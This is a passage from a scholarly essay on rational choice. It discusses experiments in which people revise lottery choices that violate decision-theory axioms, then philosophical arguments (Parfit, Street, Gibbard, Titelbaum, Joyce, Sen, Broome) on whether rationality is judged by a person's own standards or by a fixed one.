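In the third stage, the *reconciliation stage*, whenever a subject's choices conflicted with a rule she had selected, she saw the rule and the choices side by side, with an explanation of the choices the rule implied. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The new decisions could also determine her pay. The last three columns of the table give shares of the violations in the third column. These shares do not always add up to 100%, because people sometimes changed their choices but still violated the rule, or changed their choices and also dropped the rule.

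| Rule | Selected by (of 110 subjects) | Violations by those who selected it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Contraction condition | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
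| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six controls | about 10% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People resolved 277 of the 468 conflicts with real axioms by either changing their choices to fit the axiom or dropping it. They changed their choices in 79% of those 277 cases, but in only 36% of the 69 cases involving controls. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, though they decline to say that violations are mistakes in general.

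Their caution is justified, because the pooled 47% depends heavily on which questions they asked. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, and branch independence, the axiom closest to the Allais dispute, accounts for 22. The share of violations that people corrected ranges from 29% to 79% across the rows.

### Comparing axioms with their opposites

When people's choices conflicted with a control, which was an absurd rule, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. Corrected violations are therefore good evidence for an axiom only if people correct violations of it more readily than violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data to test each axiom separately, giving each person equal weight regardless of how many violations they had committed. They found a clear difference for only two of the six axioms, the contraction condition and transitivity,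 and concluded that people regard only violations of these two as mistakes.

This conclusion is too strong in the case of consistency. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, the highest rate of all. The comparison with the opposite rule fails because very few people had selected that rule, and they violated it only seven times. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that any difference would therefore be hard to detect.

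The result for independence is much more convincing, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. Each received $7, and one in ten received a bonus that depended on a decision. People who had selected independence resolved 31% of their 471 violations by changing their choices to fit it. People who had selected the opposite of independence also resolved 31% of their 216 violations by changing their choices to fit what they had selected. On these figures, a changed choice is no evidence of whether the person finds independence compelling.

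Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on the contraction condition with 451 people in the United States, who received £1.50 plus about £2.14 that depended on their decisions. Of these people, 78% selected the condition and 51% selected its opposite. Those who had selected the condition and violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the averages were 71% and 17%.

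The difference has therefore survived a second test, but it is much smaller, and most violations stood even for one of the two axioms that had done best. Half the participants also selected a rule that would overturn their own choices, which is worrying. Many of them had presumably misunderstood the rule or were not paying attention, so the same is probably true of some of the 78% who selected the real axiom.

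### Giving people a reason to refuse

Critics of Nielsen and Rehbeck suspected that their procedure favoured the axioms. Almost any sensible rule looks good next to an absurd one, and people who see a rule illustrated with coloured circles are given no reason to reject it. Only people who had selected an axiom could revise their violations of it, so the results did not include anyone who rejected an axiom at the start and would happily have kept violating it.

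Herweg and colleagues changed all of this in an experiment at the University of Bonn. They dropped the controls and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants reviewed all their choices, even those that involved no conflict, and saw all the choices relevant to an axiom together. They earned €25.95 on average, including €5 for taking part. As before, one decision determined each person's pay.

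Herweg and colleagues also displayed the lotteries so that people could compare what each would pay in the same event. One question offered these two:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and a 38% chance of nothing, while the second has a 38% chance of €9 and a 42% chance of nothing. The first is therefore better by the dominance axiom. But if the last event happens, a person who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. If she wants to avoid that regret, she has a reason to take the second. (As with Allais's choices, she could also escape the charge by counting the regret as part of the outcome.)

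Of the 237 people who saw what each lottery would pay in each event, 52% violated dominance at least once. None of the 112 people who saw the same lotteries as lists of amounts and odds violated it. The way a study displays its questions can therefore determine whether half of its participants violate dominance or none do.

Herweg and colleagues classified how each of the 237 people behaved on each of four axioms, giving 948 cases. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it. They counted it as intentional if she ended up not selecting the axiom and still violating it. In 59% of cases there was no violation before or after revision, and 16% fitted neither definition clearly. Of the remaining 240 cases (25%), about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes.

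| Axiom | Selected at the start (of 237 people) | Clear violations | Share intentional | Share intentional among people who selected the axiom at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 75 | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 41 | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 60 | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 64 | 91% | 63% |

Applying Nielsen and Rehbeck's restriction to the new data, as in the last column, lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from which people they count. The display seems to matter less at this point. Among the 112 people who saw plain lists, 71% to 87% of the clear violations of the other three axioms were intentional.

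Even with the same restriction, the results differ: only 40% of people selected branch independence in Bonn, compared with 82% in Ohio. Removing the controls may explain the difference, but the wording, diagrams and participants had also changed, so it is hard to know which change was responsible. The two experiments also used "consistency" for different axioms. In Ohio it meant giving the same answer to a repeated question, while in Bonn it meant treating two lotteries with the same odds alike even if they paid out in different events. A person who cares about regret has a reason to reject the Bonn axiom.

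"Intentional" may also be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. In about 118 of the 167 intentional cases, the person had turned the axiom down at the start and never changed her mind. Her violation could be classed as intentional if she left every decision as it was, but it could be classed as a mistake only if she went back and changed something. Turning down a choice assistant is also different from rejecting an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone may agree with a rule but see no reason to hand over the decision because she expects to follow the rule anyway. Others may simply like choosing for themselves.

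Herweg and colleagues report that 52% of the participants they could classify clearly violated at least one axiom intentionally. But they could classify fewer than half of the 237 participants, so the 52% amounts to about 55 people, or 23% of the total.

### What a changed choice is evidence of

People might correct their choices because they accept the axiom or because they guess that the experimenter wants them to be consistent. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to measure the second influence. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and paid them a flat $40.25 per session, so their choices didn't affect their pay. They split independence into six simpler axioms to make it easier to understand. A typical pair of questions described the same gamble first in two steps and then in one.

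When a student answered such a pair differently, the researchers showed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either answer, both or neither. About half the time, the researchers offered students the chance to revise a pair of answers that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs, but only 1.9% of the consistent ones.

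So the students were not changing their answers merely because someone had asked about them. This check does not rule out a subtler kind of compliance, because a student who believes that researchers like consistency would also change only the inconsistent pairs. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and cycles of preference from 38.1% to 5.3%. The effect was large, but no money was at stake, so the students lost nothing by giving more consistent answers.

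Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study included puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, which people often get wrong if they go with their first thought. Among participants with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom, compared with 27% and 30% of those with above-average scores. If corrections mainly came from careful thought about the axiom, we would expect higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the axiom less often.

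One possible explanation is that people who trust their own judgement less are readier to defer to a rule. A person who is torn between two lotteries may reasonably let an axiom decide, much as Savage used his smaller table to settle a choice he found difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. But if someone was nearly indifferent to begin with, changing the choice is only slight evidence that it was a mistake.

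### Why people leave a violation alone

Nobody has a good argument for violating dominance when regret plays no part, yet people in the Ohio experiment left almost half of their violations of it unresolved. In an appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck list the lotteries they used. One question offered these two, rearranged here as 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
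|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1.25 | $1.25 | $9.00 | $9.75 |
| Lottery B | $1.25 | $1.50 | $9.75 | $9.75 |

In this arrangement B never pays less than A, and it sometimes pays more. The subjects saw only the following odds. A had a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75, while B had a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. In that form, A appears to have one bad prize and two good ones, while B appears to have two bad prizes and one good one.

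Fifty-nine of the subjects who had selected dominance chose A. In the reconciliation stage, 20 of them switched to B to fit the axiom, 11 dropped dominance, 27 left the conflict unresolved and one made some other change. Many of the 38 who kept A probably did not see why B was better, even after the explanation, since it is hard to believe that so many people understood the comparison and still preferred A. They also had little reason to work it out, because B is worth only five cents more on average.

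Bayle and colleagues suggest that this kind of difficulty explains much of the pattern across axioms. People corrected violations of independence, branch independence and dominance least often, and all three involve mixtures of lotteries, which many people find hard to evaluate. The people who persisted would then resemble Ben, who understood none of the theorist's explanation, rather than Allais. But difficulty can't fully explain the result for independence, because Humphrey and Kruse's participants read an argument about their own choices, and many still violated the sure-thing principle.

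Some people probably left conflicts unresolved just because they were tired. In the Ohio experiment, subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and ran into more conflicts. The unresolved share rose from 33% to 65% in that version, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

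When people keep violating one axiom but correct their violations of others, their persistence is better evidence of conviction. Benjamin and colleagues found that the students' inconsistencies did not decline in either session for one axiom, which they call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. It concerns whether people should judge an outcome by comparing it with what might have happened instead. Fatigue or general confusion should have affected the other axioms too, yet the students corrected most of those violations. Allais's defenders disagree with Savage on a similar point, since they think it matters that a person who wins nothing could have had a million.

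## The case for a standard that binds whether or not the agent accepts it

Experiments can show how many people accept an axiom once they understand it, but not whether it binds the people who reject it. Defenders of the fixed standard therefore need a different kind of argument. Their best-known arguments start with imaginary people who are fully consistent but still seem irrational.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

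In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. Given a choice between agony next Tuesday and mild pain next Wednesday, he picks the agony. He has the facts right. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one to feel it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

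Parfit's argument has two premises:

1. If people are irrational only when they fail by their own standards, this man is not irrational.
2. This man is irrational.

So people can be irrational without failing by their own standards. Parfit supported the second premise in a passage that *Rational choice* quotes, writing that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". The man bases his preference only on the day of the week, which Parfit thought was no reason for it.

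The first premise is less secure than it looks. In Parfit's story, the man cares about pain normally during a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he will wish he had chosen to have the pain on Wednesday, although he has learned nothing new. If he took Gilboa's regret test on a Tuesday, his choice would count as irrational, but on any other day it would count as rational.

A trader could also exploit him, as Ahmed shows in *Rational choice*. Suppose that on Sunday the man expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he accepts 2 extra units on Tuesday to get rid of 1 on Wednesday, which leaves 7 and 4. On Tuesday morning both days matter to him, so he trades 1.5 units of that day's pain for 1.4 more on Wednesday. He now faces 5.5 and 5.4, more pain on both days than he started with.

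Ahmed replies that these trades exploit a clash between what the man wants on Monday and what he wants on Tuesday, and do not depend on his lack of reasons. The clash disappears if he is indifferent to Tuesday pain every day, including Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street calls this *consistent Tuesday indifference*. A man like this has no regrets and accepts no ruinous trades, so the first premise is true of him.

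In a 2009 paper, Street defends such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, against the charge of irrationality, and she asks readers to imagine one in detail. Her character Indy changes psychologically every Tuesday, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. He feels detached from pain that day, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He registers the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him not to dread pain on Tuesdays.

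A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So his preferences may depend on how pain feels rather than on the date. The post separates the two with a case in which Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, and a machine will produce the whole experience and block his usual detachment. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

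This is a good objection to Street's description of Indy, but Ahmed can accept it, because his argument doesn't require the Tuesday pain to be mild. He compares the man's preference to liking avocado more than broccoli, which nobody has to justify, and he points out that having no reason to keep a preference is different from having a reason to change it. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who prefers avocado normally enjoys it more, while the two pains differ only in that one is worse. Still, pointing this out wouldn't persuade the man himself.

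It is hard to judge how far we can rely on the second premise, since nobody has met such a person. Many people care less about pain next year than about equal pain next week, so their concern also depends on when the pain comes, yet most of us regard them as normal. Perhaps they are also irrational, or perhaps the Tuesday man seems irrational mainly because his pattern of concern is so unusual.

### An ideally coherent Caligula

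Allan Gibbard (1999) gives a more sinister example in *Morality as consistency in living*, a response to lectures in which Christine Korsgaard tried to derive morality from what anyone must accept in order to act at all. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, his plans fit together, and no amount of reflection would make him want anything else.

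Korsgaard's approach implies that Caligula can't really be coherent. Whenever he pursues an aim because he has chosen it, he treats his own power of choice as valuable. Other people have the same power, so consistency should lead him to value theirs too. If this argument worked, it would strongly support the self-endorsement standard, because even Caligula would fail by standards he was already committed to. But he can answer that his choices matter to him because they are his. We each give our own headaches a kind of attention we don't give strangers' headaches, without contradicting ourselves.

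Street thinks that Korsgaard's strategy fails and that a coherent Caligula is possible. On her view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with, so this Caligula has most reason to torture people. She tries to make that conclusion easier to accept by pointing out that a mind with this single aim would be very unlike a human one, including the historical Caligula's, and that our sense of what people have reason to do comes from dealing with humans. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), she also seems to separate moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. That would allow us to call Caligula's torture morally wrong while denying that he has overall reason to stop, though the rest of us would have excellent reason to stop him.

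Others answer, in line with Hume's view of ends, that Caligula can be severely criticized for his cruelty but is not irrational. Calling him irrational as well suggests that he has muddled something, and it would be odd to think his victims' main complaint was about his reasoning. His case is a serious problem for Street's theory of reasons, but it gives fairly little support to a fixed standard of *rationality*.

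The same answer works less well for the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays. He harms nobody but himself, and the only fault anyone can find is how he weighs one pain against another. We could call him imprudent instead, but the difference may be mostly verbal. If the agony he would feel on Tuesday gives him a decisive reason to choose Wednesday, and he ignores that reason, he has broken a rule that applies to him whatever he accepts. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of self-endorsement has to deny that the man has this reason, as Street and Ahmed do.

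### Coherent beliefs that the evidence does not support

The case for a fixed standard is stronger for beliefs than for tastes. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) say in *Rationality of Belief* that rationality does not determine whether someone should like the smell of tobacco, but it does rule out the belief that smoking has no bad effects on health.

They describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. He gives this a probability of 1 and chooses whatever maximises his expected utility. Then he fails his preliminary exams, and he revises his beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Let f be the probability that a great economist would fail. The probability that he is great, given that he has failed, is

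(1 × f) / (1 × f + 0 × the probability that anyone else would fail) = 1

as long as f is above zero. No exam result can lower his confidence, and the only thing left for him to conclude is that his professors aren't clever enough to understand him. He may satisfy every one of Savage's axioms throughout. Since he seems deluded all the same, satisfying the axioms is not enough to make a belief rational.

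The problem remains even if he is not completely certain. Suppose that he had allowed one chance in a million that he was ordinary, and that an ordinary student is 100 times more likely to fail an exam than a great economist is. One failure would leave him about 99.99% confident that he was a great economist. If each further failure counted as much as the first, three failures in total would bring his confidence to about 50% and four to about 1%. Enough failures would change his mind, but his confidence would have been consistent with the axioms at every stage, including the beginning. Someone who thinks that he was irrational before his first exam needs a rule about which beliefs he may start with.

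A defender of self-endorsement can look for a hidden conflict in the student's views. The student would presumably laugh at a classmate who had the same grades and the same opinion of himself. If he accepts that people in general should judge their talent by their results, his belief breaks his own rule. But he may think the rule applies only to ordinary people, and then his belief doesn't conflict with it.

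The student would surely pass Gilboa and Schmeidler's regret test, yet *Rationality of Belief*, which they wrote with Postlewaite, suggests that we should treat him as delusional. This is not an outright contradiction, because the paper does not define "rational" and relies on the ordinary sense of the word. But it shows that even people who favour a test of endorsement quickly turn to an outside standard when a belief is bizarre enough.

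Gilboa and colleagues also argue that a person can have rational beliefs without satisfying the axioms. Suppose you have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. A stranger then hands you a coin you know nothing about. A Bayesian must give each coin a definite probability of heads, and symmetry suggests 50% for both. You have a great deal of evidence about your own coin and none about the stranger's, but a single probability does not record that difference.

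Many people would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one whose bias they don't know, whether the winning side is heads or tails. No probabilities for the unknown coin can justify this. Preferring the fair coin when betting on heads implies that the unknown coin has less than a 50% chance of landing heads, and preferring it when betting on tails implies the same about tails, so the two chances would add up to less than 100%. The preference also violates the sure-thing principle, and Gilboa and colleagues report substantial evidence that people stick to choices like this after someone has explained the principle to them.

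The coins are an easy case, since their symmetry at least suggests a probability. It is harder to assign a probability to the outbreak of a war, because there are no identical past cases to count and everyone knows too much about war and peace to treat them as symmetric. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a person who insists on a precise probability here may be less rational than one who admits that she has no basis for it.

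They make a similar point about *completeness*, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Transitivity can help someone make up her mind, because her reasons for preferring A to B and B to C combine into a reason for preferring A to C. Completeness requires her to have a preference but doesn't help her find one. Following the axioms can also be impractical. A contract with 30 conditions, each of which may or may not hold, has more than a billion combinations, and a good Bayesian would need a probability for every one.

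A defender of Savage will reply that people have to choose anyway. If you must call heads or tails on the stranger's coin, you will act as if you had some probability in mind. But being forced to choose doesn't supply evidence, so the need to choose is a better argument for having a rule for choosing than for having a precise belief.

Gilboa and colleagues rank beliefs on three levels. At the top are beliefs that a person can defend with objective evidence, then beliefs that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and at the bottom irrational beliefs, which the evidence contradicts. This ranking explains what is wrong with the student and what is acceptable about the person who won't name a probability of war. It also relies on a judgement about which beliefs the evidence contradicts, and by the student's own calculations, his failed exams don't contradict anything. Gilboa and colleagues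 say that economics needs a theory of how people should form beliefs, but they don't offer one.

### Mistakes about the rules themselves

Victor, who says he has a 95% chance of being ill, makes two claims. One is about his health. The other is that good reasoners ignore base rates when they think about an individual. In a 2015 paper called *Rationality's Fixed Point*, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum argues that if the first claim is irrational, the second must be too. The core of his argument runs as follows:

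1. Nobody can rationally hold an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it.
2. Suppose that rationality requires someone to hold a certain attitude, but also permits her to believe that rationality forbids it.
3. Then she could have that permitted belief and meet every other requirement only by holding the attitude and believing that rationality forbids it, which contradicts the first step.
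4. So when rationality requires an attitude, it never permits the belief that the attitude is forbidden.

Titelbaum extends this to mistakes about rationality in general, as long as the truth is something a person could work out by thinking, without making any observations. On this view, sincerely following the wrong rules doesn't excuse bad reasoning, because accepting those rules is already a failure of rationality.

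Titelbaum's argument starts from a conflict within one person, the one Celia had when she believed her horoscope while thinking that horoscopes are worthless. People who favour the self-endorsement standard usually agree that this is irrational. The argument is interesting because Titelbaum seems to derive a fixed standard from this conflict.

But he gets one only with the help of the second step, which supposes that rationality requires some attitude of a person whatever she thinks about it. Someone who believes that every requirement depends on self-endorsement will say that nothing requires Victor to answer 2%, so he has made no mistake about what is required. The argument has more force against a compromise on which everyone must take account of base rates, but anyone who rejects that rule after thinking hard about it does so rationally. If Titelbaum is right, that position is unstable.

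Now suppose Nora has seen the count and settled on 2%. She then consults a famous statistician who has always been right before. He tells her that serious reasoners never apply base rates to individual patients and that she is irrational to believe 2%. He is playing a cruel joke, but she cannot know this. What should she believe?

Titelbaum's thesis implies that she should keep her estimate and reject what he says about the rules. Titelbaum suggests that everyone has a justification, available through reflection, for the truth about rationality, and that no testimony can defeat it. This is very demanding. People sensibly take experts' word for mathematical results they could in principle prove themselves, and it isn't obvious why the rules of reasoning should be different.

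Nora could defer to the statistician and move to 95%. Her beliefs would be consistent, and she would have followed the best advice she had. But if testimony can release her from the rule about base rates, it can presumably release her from other rules. The statistician might also tell her that it is fine to believe something she considers irrational, or that she should never listen to statisticians. Anyone who thinks she must follow the expert needs at least one rule that no expert can cancel.

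Brian Weatherson defends a third answer in his 2019 book *Normative Externalism*. He argues that what matters most is whether people's actions and beliefs are right, not whether they match the people's own views about what is right. The statistician has told Nora nothing about the disease or the test, so her estimate should stay at 2%. But Weatherson thinks people can have misleading evidence about rationality, as about anything else, so his view allows her to believe what the statistician says about the rules. She would then reasonably think both that she has a 2% chance of being ill and that it is irrational of her to think so.

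That sounds very strange, which is why Titelbaum's first step is appealing. Yet Nora would at least make sensible decisions about her treatment. She is in a similar position to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim even though he believes he ought to turn him in.

Much seems to depend on how well Nora understood the count. If she can see that only 100 of the 5,095 people are ill, she can check the statistician's claim against something she understands, and she would be wrong to abandon that understanding because he is famous. If she only memorised a formula, she has much less reason to doubt him, and it would be harsh to call her irrational for trusting him. Titelbaum's thesis doesn't account for this difference.

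Weatherson also argues more generally against judging people by their own standards. Suppose a woman believes that people should follow the evidence even when their own principles tell them not to. The self-endorsement standard judges her by her principles, but one of her principles is that people should not be judged that way. So she seems to be subject to a rule she doesn't accept. Gilboa could reply that he is explaining when theorists should use a word, not giving her a rule. That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why she should care whether the word applies to her.

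### A penalty for inaccurate beliefs

*Credences* are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. The two add up to 1.2, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. In a 1998 paper that built on mathematical work by Bruno de Finetti, the philosopher James Joyce argued that credences like these are defective because they are further from the truth than they need to be.

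One way to measure the distance is the *Brier score*, which a meteorologist devised for weather forecasts. To calculate it, we assign each statement 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, square the difference between that number and the credence, and add up the squares. A lower total is better.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
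| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The farmer's credences would be more accurate at 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the weather, and he can work this out today. Philosophers say that the new pair *accuracy-dominates* his current one.

The same is true of any pair of credences that doesn't add up to 1. Let e be the amount by which the total is too high or too low. Correcting each credence by half of e reduces the penalty by e²/2 whether or not it rains. For the farmer, e is 0.2 and the reduction is 0.02. For someone with credences of 0.61 in rain and 0.40 in no rain, the reduction is only 0.00005, but it is still guaranteed. This guaranteed improvement explains what can be wrong with the combination even if the evidence would permit either credence alone. Pairs that add up to 1 don't have this flaw, because any change that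 lowers the penalty in one kind of weather raises it in the other.

To get from this result to a rule that binds everyone, Joyce's argument needs three further claims:

1. Credences are better the closer they are to the truth.
2. The Brier score, or something sufficiently like it, measures how close they are.
3. It is irrational to hold credences when others would be more accurate however things turned out.

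The result depends on the second claim. If the score added up the differences without squaring them, both of the farmer's options would get a penalty of 1 in any weather, and nothing would be wrong with 0.6 and 0.6. Defenders of the Brier score point out that the unsquared score rewards exaggeration, since a person who is 70% confident of rain would expect a lower penalty from being certain of it. Under the Brier score, she expects to do best by staying at 70%. That is a good reason to prefer squaring, although it assumes that 70% is a reasonable credence and that a good score should not give her an incentive to change it.

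Even with a suitable score, the argument applies to only some of the people the fixed standard is supposed to cover. Victor's credences, 0.95 that he is ill and 0.05 that he isn't, add up to 1, so no other credences dominate them. If all 5,095 people with a positive result shared them, the average penalty would be about 1.77, compared with 0.04 if everyone answered 2%. But Victor has never accepted that the group is relevant to his case, and if he is ill, his penalty will be 0.005 and Nora's 1.92. To criticise him, we need the evidence about base rates as well as the aim of accuracy.

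The first claim raises a different problem. Suppose the farmer wants rain for his crops and sunshine for his daughter's wedding tomorrow, and being fairly confident of both cheers him up. When someone shows him the table, he agrees with the arithmetic but says that 0.02 is little to give up for a good mood. If he cares about accuracy, the argument shows him that his credences defeat his own aim, much like a money pump with accuracy in place of money. If he doesn't, it is hard to see what reason the argument gives him to change them.

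One answer is that belief by its nature aims at the truth. A person can hope for two incompatible things, but a state that did not respond at all to evidence about the weather would not be a belief about the weather. This is plausible, but the farmer does respond to evidence, since he would lower his credence in sunshine if he saw storm clouds. He only declines to remove a small remaining inaccuracy, and wishful thinking shows that a state can be much less responsive to evidence than his and still be a belief.

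Another answer is that credences can be bad *as credences* whether or not the person who holds them minds. A chess move that loses the queen for nothing is a bad move even if the player is trying to lose to a child. I think this is right as far as it goes, and it lets us evaluate the farmer without his approval. But the player had a good reason to make the bad move, and the farmer can likewise admit that his credences are poor and ask why he should change them.

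### Why an agent who rejects the standard should meet it

Ahmed thinks a theory of rationality must answer this in a way the agent can appreciate, and he designed his own test to do so. He complains that other philosophers often settle what is rational by intuition, and he discusses an example by Andy Egan. A man can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not enough to die for it. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he believes only a psychopath would press the button.

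Causal decision theory recommends pressing, because pressing can't turn him into a psychopath and he probably isn't one already. Nearly everyone finds this irrational. *Rational choice* imagines a convinced follower of the theory who concedes that he is irrational in the sense of violating people's intuitions, and then asks, "But so what?" He wants what he considers the best effects, and other people's finding his choice strange gives him no reason to want anything else.

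Parfit's side can say that the agony itself gives the man who ignores Tuesdays a reason to care about it, and that asking for a further reason is confused, like asking why one should do what one has most reason to do. But the man denies that Tuesday's agony is a reason at all, and Parfit can only repeat that it is. Ahmed allows that there may be a sense of "ought" in which the man ought to care, but replies that the man can go on violating that "ought" without ever going wrong by his own standards.

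Some philosophers try to derive the standard from what it is to be an agent. Korsgaard's argument about Caligula does this, as does the claim that belief aims at truth. They argue that nobody can opt out of acting and believing, so nobody can opt out of the standards that come with them. David Enoch objected in 2006 that a person could ask why he should care about being an agent, when he could be a "shmagent", something very similar that isn't subject to those standards. Even if he can't stop being an agent, that does not by itself give him a reason to meet the standards.

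A more down-to-earth answer is that reasoning well has practical benefits. If Victor acts on his 95%, he may agree to an operation he almost certainly doesn't need. He wants to be healthy, so he has a reason of his own to get the probability right. This is often the best thing to say to someone who reasons badly, but it appeals to what that person already wants. It also fails for people who are better off with their irrational beliefs, such as the cheerful farmer, or BX, whose belief in his relationship gave him hope.

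Defenders of the self-endorsement standard must likewise explain why a person should meet standards merely because they are hers. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny doubted that people have any reason to be coherent as such. When a woman believes she has conclusive reason to stop smoking but doesn't intend to, she feels pressure to form the intention. Kolodny attributes this pressure to the reason she believes she has for stopping, not to any separate reason to make her attitudes agree. If her belief is false, she may have no reason to stop, though it will seem to her that she does.

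This account explains why telling people they fail by their own standards usually has some effect on them. It gives no such explanation for Victor, because he does not believe he has any reason to answer 2%.

It may be a mistake to demand that everyone who breaks a standard could be persuaded to accept it. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts one statement, and accepts that if it is true then a second must be true, but refuses to accept the second. Achilles adds the rule of inference as another premise. The tortoise accepts that too and still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. No argument can compel someone who won't draw conclusions, but we don't infer from this that logic fails to apply to the tortoise.

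For beliefs, this suggests a fairly modest reply to Ahmed. The count of 5,095 people is a reason for Victor to think he is probably healthy, just as wet pavements are a reason to think it has rained. He can refuse to consider it, but his refusal doesn't change how the numbers are related to his chance of being ill. It is harder to find anything that would bind preferences in this way. Parfit would point to how the pain feels, which is at least a fact about the Tuesday man's own future. Someone who understands the independence axiom and still prefers A and D has not overlooked a fact of either kind, so it is much less clear what would bind her.

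## Whether inconsistency can be identified without an outside standard

A person's preferences can contradict each other even if no outside rule binds them. Defenders of the self-endorsement standard rely on this, because a critic seems able to point out a contradiction without having an opinion about what the person ought to want. But the critic must show that there is a contradiction, which is harder with choices than with statements.

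### The last apple in the bowl

A dinner guest would like some fruit, but only one apple is left in the bowl, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Write x for taking nothing, y for taking the first apple and z for taking the second. Her choices are then

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

A woman accepts an apple when there are two but turns down the same apple when it is the only one left, which violates the contraction condition. Yet nobody who knew she was being polite would find her choices inconsistent.

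Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Choices can't contradict each other the way statements can, because taking an apple doesn't state anything. Suppose a guest takes an apple when two are left but declines when only one is left. Her choices conflict if she cares only about getting an apple, but not if she also cares about leaving the last one for someone else.

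In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an example in which the menu itself carries information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers salmon to steak until the waiter mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He takes this as a sign of a good cook and sensibly orders the steak, though he too violates the contraction condition.

Ahmed doesn't treat the contraction condition as a general requirement, but his own test has a similar problem. If the two apples are in separate bowls and the guest picks a bowl before deciding whether to take its apple, she will leave the apple and end up with nothing, although she would have taken one from a bowl of two. She fails the test unless Ahmed counts taking the last apple in a bowl as a different outcome from taking an apple, and his definition doesn't settle whether it is.

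Sen uses "external" to mean external to the choices. The guest's manners are external in that sense, but they are still her own. His argument therefore counts against judging people by their behaviour alone, not against judging them by their own standards. We can find out whether her choices conflict by asking her. If she says that she never takes the last of anything, the apparent conflict disappears. If she says that she doesn't care about manners, wanted the apple and can't think why she left it, she has failed by her own standards. She may be wrong about herself, since she may have been shy rather than polite, but we can find that out without having any view of our own about table manners.

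### Maurice's holiday

John Broome raised a harder problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who can visit Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. Maurice's preferences depend on which two of these options he is offered.

| Offer | Maurice prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
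| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

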